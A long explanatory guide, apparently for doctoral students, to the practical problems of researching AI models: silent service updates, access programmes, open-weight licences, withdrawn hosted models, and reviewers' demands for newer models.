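On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models processed images, without changing the models' names. It advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations, so a student who had tested GPT-6 Sol on screenshots that week had to start again. OpenAI had made a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March, eight days after that model's release, and told customers that they didn't need to do anything. That was probably right for companies, but a student who had collected half of her data before the fix would have to account for the change.

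OpenAI announced both changes. If it hadn't, the student would have seen only a rise in her scores and might have attributed it to her latest prompt. It is very hard for someone outside the company to tell an unannounced change from luck or a bug in their own code.

Pinning a dated snapshot avoids the trouble with names like chat-latest, but some of the software around the model can still change. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster and said the weights had not changed. Such a change can still alter tiny rounding errors, which occasionally lead the model to pick a different token when two are nearly tied. Some models may not have a dated name to pin. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra lists the default snapshot as gpt-6-astra, without a date.

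According to an Anthropic release note of 3 November 2026, text from Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which customers had already been using for months, carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps to identify machine-written text. Anthropic adds that Sonnet 4.6 may omit the watermark when a request changes the temperature. This suggests that the watermark affects how the service picks tokens, though the note doesn't explain the method. The effect on a sycophancy score is probably negligible. A student of writing style or word choice has more reason to worry, and she should record whether she collected each reply before or after 3 November.

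The best protection is to repeat an old condition whenever she adds a new one. If a reviewer asks for a control six months later, she runs it alongside a fresh sample of the original experiment and checks that the original result still holds. She needs about 1,100 conversations from each date to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in a model's rate of giving in from 20 to 25 per cent. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, repeating that sample would cost about $10. The repeat would keep her from mistaking a change in the service for the effect of her control, though it wouldn't show what had changed.

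### Who may use the service

Some models are available only to approved customers. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes, and everybody else gets Fable 5.2. OpenAI similarly restricts access to its specialised cybersecurity and biology models. A student who measures what AI systems can do for an attacker may therefore have to test a public model that refuses many of her requests, and a low score could reflect the refusals more than a lack of ability.

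Data rules can keep a student from using a model even if the developer would accept her as a user. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for 30 days unless it expressly agrees otherwise. If her university's ethics board approved her interviews on the condition that no outside company store them, she can't send them to either model without such an agreement.

Safety testing can break a developer's rules. A student who studies jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, has to send hundreds of requests that look like abuse. Anthropic does not exempt researchers in its access programme from its usage policy, and it acts when an organisation's prompts exceed its thresholds for violations. A student already working closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, which favours people with connections, and jailbreak researchers can also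 apply to a bug bounty programme. OpenAI also holds safety researchers to its usual policies, and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells those who think they were wrongly banned for their research to appeal. In their guidance for researchers, neither company promises a decision before a conference deadline. If a research group shares one account, a student's jailbreak tests could also make her colleagues lose access, so she should probably use a separate account that the developer knows about.

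Both companies' research programmes mainly provide money:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Usual grant | Up to $1,000 in API credits | $1,000 in API credits |
| Applications reviewed | March, June, September and December | First Monday of each month |
| Models | Publicly available models | Standard models, no fine-tuning |
| Location | Countries where OpenAI supports its API | Countries where Claude is available |
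| Exemption from usage rules | No | No |

OpenAI's credits last a year, and a student who moves to another university can't take them with her. OpenAI says successful applicants should expect their credits four to six weeks after the quarterly review, so a student who applies in early April may not receive any until late July or August. Anthropic says it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, and it doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants.

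For text-only experiments, $1,000 buys about 110,000 conversations with GPT-6.2 Sol or 28,000 with Fable 5.2, assuming 500 input tokens and 800 output tokens per conversation and no extra reasoning. A student who can pay for a few hundred conversations herself shouldn't wait for a grant. Credits don't restore a missing setting or give access to a restricted model, and those problems are harder to solve.

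Free chat subscriptions are even less useful for this purpose. The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) describes an OpenAI offer of a free year for faculty and postdoctoral researchers, which has had a waiting list since August. Anthropic's terms exclude the API from its discounted plan for scientists. Anthropic says that even participants in its own safety fellowship mainly use open-source models and public APIs.

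In special cases, Anthropic lets researchers use certain retired models through the API at the standard price, which could help a student who needs Claude Opus 3 for a last control. Its instructions for requesting access conflict. The help page, dated March 2026, describes a separate form for retired models, whereas the release note on Opus 4.1's retirement in August 2026 directs researchers to the External Researcher Access Program. A student with a deadline should try both, preferably before the model is retired.

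### Which changes stop which experiments

| What the thesis needs | Changes that could stop it | What the student can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Text replies | Loss of zero temperature or prefill, a ban, an identity or country rule | Repeat old and new conditions together at the default settings |
| Output probabilities | A model that returns none, such as GPT-6 Astra | Estimate them from repeated replies, or use open weights |
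| Reasoning text | Summaries in place of the full text, limits on edited conversations | Use an open-weight reasoning model such as gpt-oss |
| Fine-tuning of a closed model | A ban on new jobs, the base model's shutdown | Question existing versions until the base model shuts down |
| Internal activations | None of these, once she has downloaded the weights | Run new controls on her own copy |
| Training history | None of these, once she has downloaded the checkpoints | Run new controls on her own copies |

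## Licences, hosting and discontinued families of open-weight models

A student who has downloaded a model's weights can ignore shutdown dates and withdrawn settings, but the licence still limits what she may do with the weights and what she may publish. The developer may also stop making similar models. Many students never download the weights and instead rent access from a hosting company, which, like OpenAI, can withdraw a model while they still need it for their theses.

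### What the licences allow

Some developers use standard software licences. EleutherAI released Pythia under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and republish the model as long as they pass on the licence text and mark the files they changed. Alibaba's Qwen3 has the same licence, as does OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes with its training data. Some older Qwen models have stricter terms, so a student should read the licence of the exact model she plans to use.

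OpenAI released GPT-2 under a modified MIT licence. OpenAI's *Modified MIT License* (2021), which covers part of the image generator DALL-E, gives an idea of the changes. OpenAI asks people to use the model responsibly and disclose that they used it, but otherwise lets them copy, change and sell it.

Meta wrote its own licences for Llama and changed them from one version to the next.

| Model | Licence | Training an unrelated model on its outputs | Publishing a modified version | Regional exclusion |
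|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Modified MIT | Allowed | Keep the copyright notice | None |
| Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Include the licence, mark changed files | None |
| Llama 2 | Meta's own | Forbidden | Include the licence and an attribution notice | None |
| Llama 3 | Meta's own | Forbidden | As Llama 2, and start the name with "Llama 3" | None |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's own | Allowed if the new model's name starts with "Llama" | As Llama 2, and start the name with "Llama" | None |
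| Llama 3.2, Llama 4 | Meta's own | As Llama 3.1 | As Llama 3.1 | EU, for models that process images |

The rule on outputs matters in safety research because students often use one model to make training data for another. Say a student wants to know whether a small model can learn to spot sabotage from a larger model's judgements, so she trains a Pythia model on 20,000 transcripts labelled by Llama 3 70B. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences prohibit this, but Meta has allowed it since Llama 3.1. She should therefore use Llama 3.1 or later. If she publishes the monitor, its name must begin with "Llama", although it contains none of Llama's weights.

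Publishing a fine-tuned Llama takes a little more care. Suppose a student trains Llama 3.2 3B on bad medical advice and publishes the model so that other groups can check her result. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires her to include a copy of the licence and a notice file, to display "Built with Llama" prominently, for example at the top of the model's web page, and to start the model's name with "Llama", as in Llama-BadDoctor-3B. This takes perhaps ten minutes, and none of it applies if she keeps the model to herself.

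Meta's use policies are a bigger obstacle to some experiments. In its policy for Llama 4, Meta forbids users to present the model's outputs as human-written. A student of persuasion might want to tell half of her participants that a model's message came from a person, to see whether they trust it more. That would apparently break Meta's policy even if her ethics board approved the deception. Meta invites researchers to write to it about uses the policy forbids and decides case by case, so she should ask well before she recruits participants.

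The regional exclusion affects many European students. Meta grants no rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies based there, and both of the Llama 4 models it released are multimodal. A student who lives in Munich therefore has no licence to run either model herself, even for text-only experiments, though she may use somebody else's product that contains one. She may still run the small text models in Llama 3.2.

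Meta makes an exception for people who live in the EU but work for a company elsewhere, provided they use the model for that work. A doctoral student who lives in Konstanz and is employed by the University of Zurich might qualify, if Meta treats a university as a company. A student who moves from Boston to Berlin in her third year should ask Meta before she runs Llama 4 there.

### Whether new terms bind an old copy

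When a developer tightens its licence, the new terms normally apply only to the models it releases under them. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence covers only that version's weights, code and documentation, and no clause lets Meta replace its terms with those of a later version. The licence takes effect when the student accepts it or gets access to the model, and it continues until terminated. Meta can end it if she breaks the terms, and it ends automatically if she sues, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe her intellectual property.

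Meta licenses Llama versions separately. It has allowed training other models on their outputs since Llama 3.1, but it did not extend that permission to Llama 3, so a student who has both has to follow different rules for each.

The main weakness of Meta's licence is its acceptable use policy, which the licence includes by linking to a web page that Meta can edit. The licence doesn't make clear whether a student has to follow the policy as it stood when she accepted it or as it stands today, and a court could decide either way. Saving a dated copy of the policy with the weights would at least let her show what she agreed to.

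If Meta ended her licence, she would have to delete the model and stop using it. She would probably have to delete her fine-tuned versions too, because they consist largely of Llama's weights. The deletion duty covers the model and its documentation, so she could probably keep the replies she had saved, and with them most of a finished chapter. A legal dispute with Meta is unlikely, though.

 Meta has little to gain from pursuing a student over a missing notice file.

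Apache 2.0 is safer because its copyright licence is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. If EleutherAI released a new Pythia under stricter terms, students could still use the 2023 models and publish modified versions of them.

### The end of the Llama line

A developer can also stop adding to a family without changing its files or licence. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and its two models scored poorly, with 18 and 13 points on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 52 on the same index. It was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a "clean break" from Llama.

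A student who had planned to repeat her Llama 3 study on the next Llama model could no longer do so, and for four months she couldn't download any new Meta model.

Meta then returned to open weights under the Muse name. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model made by distillation, which means Meta trained it to imitate a larger model. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as designed to run on a laptop. Its licence is Apache 2.0, which the software developer Willison considers a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old" (*Introducing Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Glimmer also processes images, and Apache 2.0 excludes no region, so the student in Munich can use it.

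On 15 October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Three days earlier it had announced its newest models, Wonder, which it keeps closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported. Meta's developer site still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 but nothing after them. Students can therefore expect more open models from Meta, but probably not its best ones, and probably not under the Llama name.

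The old Llama models still work, but the student has lost a clean way to study change over time. Suppose she found that Llama 3 refuses dangerous requests through a single direction in its activations, and wants to know whether Meta's later training altered this. Meta changed the model design, training method and data selection for Muse, and Glimmer then also learned by imitation. If Glimmer refuses in a different way, she can't tell which of these changes is responsible. If it refuses in the same way, that is stronger evidence than finding the same result in another Llama, because so much else is different.

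Software support is a smaller worry. Hugging Face, where most developers publish open weights, announced in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) that it had Glimmer working in three popular programs for running models on the day of its release. Those programs also run Llama 3, and their maintainers are unlikely to drop a model with so many users.

Tools for studying a model's internals are more fragile. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are small networks that split a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Researchers have to train a separate set for each model. If the groups that publish them move to Qwen or Muse, a student working on Llama 3 keeps the existing sets but has to train any improved versions herself. She may also find fewer new papers to compare her results with.

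Some signs suggest that attention has moved. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B became the most-liked model on Hugging Face in September 2026, a month after its release, according to a headline item in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). But likes are a poor guide to what safety researchers study. GPT-2 is still a common subject seven years after OpenAI finished releasing it, because enough people kept building tools for it. A student whose model family is discontinued has reason to worry mainly if few other researchers use it.

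### Rented copies of open models

Students rent open-weight models because the large ones don't fit on their machines. A model with P billion parameters, each stored in b bits, needs about

M = P × b / 8

gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits. At that precision Google's Gemma 3 12B needs 24 gigabytes, which one research graphics card can hold, while Llama 3.1 70B needs 140. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, needs about 1,630. It uses only 42 billion of them for any one token, which saves computation, but all 816 billion have to be in memory. Meta says that two Mac Studio computers can run it, presumably in a compressed form. At 4 bits it would need 408 gigabytes, though compression can change a model's answers.

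A rented model can disappear within weeks of a study. For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) used one commercial host to ask open-weight models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, repeating the request several times to see how often each model's list changed. The measurements ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026. When Sarkar requested all fifteen models named in the study again on 17 August, ten were gone. The host's error messages showed that it had retired three on 16 June and seven on 15 July.

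The host withdrew four of the eight models in Sarkar's main comparison less than five weeks after the last measurement. GPT-5, by contrast, will have lasted sixteen months. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because the host may have offered the four models for months before Sarkar used them. One host is too few to estimate how often this happens, but this case shows that open weights don't protect a student who depends on a copy hosted by someone else.

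The withdrawals also left Sarkar unable to explain one result. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, had never returned a usable reply. An earlier version of the study concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, were structurally inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the study's program timed out after 60 seconds on any request, which may have cut off models that reason at length before they answer. A rerun with a longer limit might have settled the question, but the host had retired DeepSeek V3.1. Sarkar withdrew the claim and left the cause open.

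Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, and could still redo several of the analyses from them.

Sarkar checked the host but not whether the weights were still available for download. If they are, a student who loses access to a rented Gemma 3 12B can run it on her own machine or rent it elsewhere, which is impossible with a closed model. The new copy may behave differently, because hosts compress weights to different degrees and choose their own default settings. Sarkar could not verify which weights had produced the responses. The student can compare two copies only while both are running, by sending the same few hundred prompts to each. She should do this when she starts the chapter, because a host may give her little time to do it later.

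Renting a hosted model also brings a second set of terms. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, advises companies not to treat a hosted service's terms as the licence for the downloadable weights, and notes that Amazon Bedrock may attach further conditions to other developers' models. Llama supports changes to temperature and top_p, but Meta notes that each implementation determines whether users can make them. A student may therefore lose the option of setting temperature to zero on a hosted Llama model, even though it still works on her own copy.

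Licences can also affect the choice of hosts. Academic researchers may use Muse Spark Open for free, but a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Few students can run a model that large themselves, so they depend on hosts that have signed the agreement or are too small to need one.

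### Removed files and the sale of Hugging Face

Developers sometimes take down the weights themselves. Llama 3.1 70B appears to be missing from Meta's own download process, and Meta tells people who ask for it that Llama 3.3 70B is a "high-performance replacement". The newer model is probably an adequate replacement for a company with a chatbot, but it doesn't help a student who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B for two chapters and now needs the unmodified model as a control.

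She might well have deleted her own copy, since it takes up 140 gigabytes and university computing clusters often limit storage or delete old files. Meta's licence lets others redistribute the model, so she may find it elsewhere, though she would have to check that it was the original.

Hugging Face is the obvious place to look for open-weight models. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion in September 2026, but nothing seems to have changed yet for students who download models. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that the sale still needed regulators' approval and that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

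Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will support open models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's hardware. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* reports a more formal commitment, in a filing with the US financial regulator, that people can continue to upload and download models of their choosing. This is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model will stay available, because developers can already delete their own models from the site. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, so a change in its policy would also affect many theses at once.

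### Bans on a developer's models

Nvidia warned that governments might restrict open-weight models or models from China, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). Such restrictions would affect many students, because Chinese companies make a large share of the strongest open-weight models. A university or funder could also impose its own ban.

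A student in that position needs to know whether the ban covers only the company's app and API or also its weights. If she runs Qwen on a university machine, her prompts never reach Alibaba, so there is no obvious reason for a rule meant to keep data from the company to cover her experiment. But an administrator might write the rule more broadly, for example by banning all software from a named developer, and then she couldn't use the model even though it still worked. She should get a written answer from her university's IT or research office before she starts the chapter, since new staff may not honour an informal assurance.

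## When reviewers ask for current models

Reviewers may consider a student's model out of date even if it still works and its licence suits her. Often the model was new when she chose it, but the main machine learning conferences take four to five months to decide on a paper, and after a rejection she has to submit it elsewhere and wait again.

### From experiment to decision

Suppose a student wants to measure how well AI agents can break into a company's network. In December 2025 she chooses Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November. She builds 50 simulated networks and has the model attack each one ten times. It gets in on 60 of the 500 attempts, or 12 per cent. She submits the paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and plans to try ICLR, another large one, if NeurIPS rejects it.

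| Stage | Date | Age of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Submission to NeurIPS | 6 May 2026 | 5 months |
| NeurIPS reviews | 22 July 2026 | 8 months |
| NeurIPS decision | 24 September 2026 | 10 months |
| Submission to ICLR | 25 September 2026 | 10 months |
| ICLR reviews | 5 November 2026 | 11 months |
| ICLR decision | Late January 2027 (estimate) | 14 months |

The first two dates come from NeurIPS and the third from a listing site, *Conference Information*. ICLR set the September deadline in its call for papers and gives the date of the reviews on its home page. The estimate in the last row assumes that ICLR follows its previous calendar. ICLR listed 22 January as the decision date for the 2026 conference, though its *Call for Papers* had planned 25 January.

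Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were already available when she submitted. Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 came out before she saw her reviews, and GPT-6 Astra came out before the decision. A reviewer in July could fairly say that Opus 4.5 was several releases behind, even though it was only weeks old when she started and the work took five months. If she had started with a six-month-old model, every age in the table would be about six months higher. The ICLR decision would arrive around when Anthropic retires Opus 4.5.

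The calendar also leaves very little time for revision between the two conferences. ICLR abstracts were due on 18 September, six days before NeurIPS announced its decisions, and full papers were due the day after the decisions. To meet the full-paper deadline, she would have had to plan any new experiments from the July reviews and run them in August, before she knew whether she needed them. She would also have had to check that the double-submission rules let her register the abstract.

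Papers on language have a shorter route. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for the main conferences in natural language processing, works in two-month cycles, according to its *Area Chair Guidelines*. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a paper, sums them up in a meta-review with a score. The student can then commit the paper to a conference, which makes its own decision. Among the low scores, 2 means that she could finish the revisions by the next cycle, and 1.5 means that she couldn't. A request for one more model might therefore delay her by about two months or about four, depending partly on how much work the area chair thinks it involves.

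### How old the models in published papers are

Three audits from 2026 measured how far published research lags behind the newest models. They used different metrics, and none focused on AI safety.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old, about nine months. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles but only 56 for the 14 preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. One article appeared three days after its journal accepted it, and its newest model was already about 287 days old. Iacono picked the studies by hand for variety and coded them alone, so the figures describe only those 40 studies.

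The lag has grown, at least in medicine. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research 2023 to 2026*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) searched PubMed and found 11,628 records. For the half that named a model in the title or abstract, they measured the time between the newest model's release and publication. The mean rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

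Part of that rise is automatic. If a developer stops releasing models in a family, the family gets one quarter older every quarter, even if researchers don't change their habits. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if researchers had kept to their 2023 mix of families. It actually grew by 0.329. Researchers' moves to newer models therefore offset

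1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56 per cent

of the drift.

The largest audit measured capability instead of time. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper they calculated

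gap = score of the best public model on the test date − score of the best model in the paper.

The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

That figure depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place, because only 18.4 per cent of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read give test dates. For the others, they assumed that the tests came 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap fell to 3.83 points when they assumed a full year instead, and rose to 14.84 when they assumed no delay, which is roughly how far behind the models were on the day the papers came out.

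In the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This is close to the result for a one-year delay, so a 180-day delay may be too short. But authors who report test dates may also choose models more carefully, and reporting varies by field, with 28 per cent of medical papers giving a date compared with 5 per cent of coding papers. The 3.52-point gap is the better estimate for papers that report their dates, but nobody knows how well it describes the rest.

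Vague model names add to the uncertainty. When an abstract mentioned only "ChatGPT", Gringras and Salahshoor treated it as GPT-3.5 from June 2023. Assuming newer models for later papers lowered the median gap from 10.45 to 9.01. The medical study groups ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, so it may also overstate the lag.

In the medical study, the typical randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, against three months for the typical preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model explains this gap better than the length of the study does. The gap disappeared among studies of families that had received a new release since the start of 2024. The trials looked dated because 62 per cent of them had tested a family with no release since then, compared with 16 per cent of preprints. Only 22 trials tested a more current family, so slow research could still have a modest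 effect. This suggests that the model a student chooses in her first month matters at least as much as how fast she works afterwards.

The lag is probably smaller in AI safety than in medicine or education, since safety researchers post many preprints and often work close to the AI companies. In *Frontier Lag*, the median gap ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. None of the three audits determined why researchers chose their models, though the reasons could include cost, access or habit. None reran old experiments on new models to see whether the conclusions changed.

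### The case for newer models and the case against

Critics of old models worry mainly about what readers will conclude. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general, and that the odds of an abstract doing so increase by about 23 per cent with each year of publication. In their hypothetical example, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without tools and reports that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper then repeats this as a finding about AI, and a doctor believes it.

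In AI safety, that kind of mistake could be worse. An official who reads that AI agents rarely break into company networks may delay a defence that is already overdue. A single new generation of models can make such a statement false. Iacono cites OpenAI's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, where GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent and GPT-5 scored 74.9. OpenAI tested the two models with different set-ups, which may explain some of the rise.

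Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions about AI test models that are further behind current ones. They had expected this pattern because researchers who want AI to fail might pick weak models, but the difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance.

The ACL Rolling Review rules for reviewers list sixteen common criticisms that are often not real weaknesses, each with a code that authors can cite. One of these, H13, is a request for extra experiments. A paper needs only enough evidence to support its claims, so a reviewer who insists on another experiment has to explain why a claim depends on it. Without that explanation, the request is a suggestion and not a reason to reject.

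ACL Rolling Review says in H14 that reviewers should request a comparison with a closed model only if it "directly bears on the claim". Such a model may have been trained on the test questions, and outsiders know too little about it to interpret its score. ACL Rolling Review also objects to the idea that scientific questions can only be studied with the best models, because many questions need more openness than those models offer.

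Several other entries help a student with an older model. H5 says a paper doesn't have to beat the best published result unless it claims to. H15 rejects the complaint that the authors should have done something else, as long as their work answers their question. H16 tells reviewers not to list a paper's stated limitations as weaknesses, so she can admit that her model is old without giving them an objection. H3 requires reviewers who say a result isn't new to cite the earlier work. H1 and H6 defend results that are unsurprising or negative.

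The same guidelines also give reviewers some good objections. Under M4, they can ask whether the authors explained their choice of models and tied it to their claims. R2 covers claims that are broader than the sample, and one of its examples is "LLMs of a certain size != LLMs". Under G2, a student can't defend a bad choice merely by pointing out that earlier papers made it.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. The critics object most to sweeping claims about AI, and a reviewer who follows the ACL Rolling Review guidelines would object to those too. They differ over a paper that tests an old model and describes it accurately. Such a paper doesn't break the guidelines, but a critic could still ask what anyone will learn from it.

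ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to score a paper's excitement as well as its soundness. The excitement score reflects the reviewer's taste and needs no explicit reasons, so a reviewer who finds GPT-4o boring can mark down a paper that uses it without citing any flaw. Good conferences receive more sound papers than they can accept, so a low excitement score can matter.

### A capability claim and a mechanism claim

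Whether a request for a newer model is fair depends on the claim it is meant to test, and the break-in study could support several. If the abstract says that AI agents cannot yet reliably break into company networks, a reviewer in July 2026 is right to ask about GPT-5.6, because the claim is about AI at that time and Opus 4.5 is no longer a good guide to it. Under H14, the reviewer can ask for this even though GPT-5.6 is a closed model.

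If the abstract says that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts in early 2026, results from later models can't make that false. Adding a result for GPT-5.6 would make the paper more interesting, but under H13 a reviewer's request for one is a suggestion. Whether a claim about a trend needs a newer model depends on how strong the claim is. If the student also tested Claude Opus 4 and found a success rate of 3 per cent, she can report the rise from 3 to 12 without a third model. But two models are thin evidence that success rates are climbing fast, so if she writes that, a reviewer could reasonably ask for the newest model.

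Suppose a student makes a claim about mechanism, such as that Llama 3 refuses dangerous requests by way of a single direction in its activations. If a reviewer asks for the same test on GPT-5.6, she can't run it, because OpenAI doesn't give her the activations. But if her title says "language models" instead of "Llama 3", R2 applies and she should test at least one more family with open weights. That family doesn't have to be new, since a two-year-old model from another developer may tell her more than Meta's latest release.

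| What the abstract claims | What the reviewer asks for | How the rules treat it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents cannot yet break into company networks | A test of GPT-5.6 | Fair |
| Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts in early 2026 | A test of GPT-5.6 | A suggestion |
| Llama 3 refuses through a single direction | The same test on GPT-5.6 | Not reasonable |
| Llama 3 refuses through a single direction | The same test on Qwen3 | A suggestion |
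| Language models refuse through a single direction | The same test on Qwen3 | Fair |

A claim about a mechanism can still require tests on a current model. If the student says her finding explains how today's chatbots refuse requests, or proposes a defence that companies should adopt, she is making a claim about present systems and should test a recent one. Newer models may also no longer show the behaviour she explains, in which case her explanation would still be correct for Llama 3 but useful to fewer people.

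### How often reviewers ask for more

Reviewers sometimes demand extra experiments without giving a reason, though nobody has a good estimate of how often. In *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to search 684 reviews from ACL Rolling Review in 2022 for passages that looked like one of the criticisms on a list of lazy criticisms given to reviewers. Doctoral students then sorted 500 of these passages by type. Unjustified requests for extra experiments were the most common type, ahead of complaints about novelty and language errors.

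This shows that the demand is common among weak criticisms, but it doesn't show what share of all reviews contain it, because GPT-4 had already selected the passages. The type covers requests for any extra experiment, including ones on new datasets, so requests for other models are only part of it. Trained annotators agreed only moderately on the types. The reviews also date from 2022, before H14 existed and before developers released a leading model every few weeks.

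Purkayastha and colleagues also cite a report on the 2023 ACL conference, in which criticisms of this kind made up 24.3 per cent of the problems that authors reported with their reviews. Authors annoyed by their reviews aren't neutral judges, but the figure suggests that many reviewers don't follow the list.

The three audits can't show whether using an old model lowers a paper's chance of acceptance, because they contain only papers that appeared. Gringras and Salahshoor say that their design cannot isolate the effect of peer review. A proper test would need to include rejected papers and account for the possibility that groups with little money use older models and have weaker papers for other reasons. ICLR would be a good place to try, since it publishes the reviews of rejected papers too. A student can already read ICLR's reviews to see what reviewers said about recent papers on the model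 she has in mind.

She also shouldn't read too much into one rejection. ACL Rolling Review describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two sets of reviewers. The committees were fairly reliable at rejecting weak papers, but on the rest their decisions agreed about as often as they would by chance. Even if a reviewer mentions the old model in a rejected paper, other reviewers might have accepted the paper with the same model.

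### New models during resubmission

ACL Rolling Review lets reviewers hold a missing comparison against a paper only if the other work was published at least three months before the deadline. A preprint alone doesn't count as published. When a student resubmits, the three months are still counted back from her original deadline, which limits how much the standard can change between rounds.

If the break-in study had been submitted there on 6 May 2026, the cut-off would have been 6 February, before the release of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The same cut-off would have applied to a resubmission in the autumn. However, the rule is about related work and doesn't specify whether a model release counts. The student can argue that it should, but an area chair could disagree.

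She can also ask for the same reviewers or new ones. Returning reviewers should not raise problems they didn't mention the first time, so they shouldn't ask for a model that came out in the meantime. If one of them is unavailable, the substitute has to treat any new point as a suggestion unless it concerns a critical soundness issue. If she asks for new reviewers, they form their own opinion first. A student worried about her model's age should therefore usually keep the old reviewers, unless they disliked the paper for other reasons.

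As an exception to this protection, returning reviewers may raise new problems if the revision produced contradictory or questionable findings. Suppose she voluntarily adds GPT-5.6 and it breaks into 40 per cent of the networks, but her abstract still says that AI agents rarely succeed. The reviewers would then have a legitimate new objection. She should still report the result, and change the abstract before she resubmits.

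None of this helps her if she moves from NeurIPS to ICLR. She gets new reviewers there, who start from scratch.

### What a student can run before the discussion closes

The time authors have to answer reviewers varies widely. In its October 2024 cycle, ACL Rolling Review gave authors and reviewers four days for discussion. For its 2026 conference, ICLR allowed 22 days, from the release of reviews on 11 November to the end of discussion on 3 December. NeurIPS opened its 2026 discussion five days after releasing reviews.

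A student who only needs text replies can often test another model in a day or two. The break-in study is more expensive because each attempt involves many steps. If an attempt costs $4, repeating all 500 on a new model costs $2,000, twice the usual research grant from OpenAI or Anthropic. A mechanism study is less expensive but takes longer. The student would have to record new activations, find the direction again and check that her way of counting refusals works on the new model. That might take a week or two, which would fit within ICLR's window but not within the four days.

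Iacono suggests the cheaper option of rerunning a small set of cases chosen in advance. Before she submits, the student could pick ten of her 50 networks, including some that Opus 4.5 broke into and some that it didn't. If a reviewer asks about GPT-5.6, she can run 100 attempts on those ten for $400 and compare them with Opus 4.5's attempts on the same networks.

Suppose Opus 4.5 got into the ten networks in 12 of 100 attempts and GPT-5.6 gets in 35 times. That is good evidence that the newer model is stronger on these networks, but not that it would succeed in 35 per cent of attempts on all 50, because she picked the ten deliberately. Repeated attempts on the same network also tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 attempts on ten networks provide less information than attempts on 100 separate networks would. She can report the result as a check on the main finding without changing the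 headline figure.

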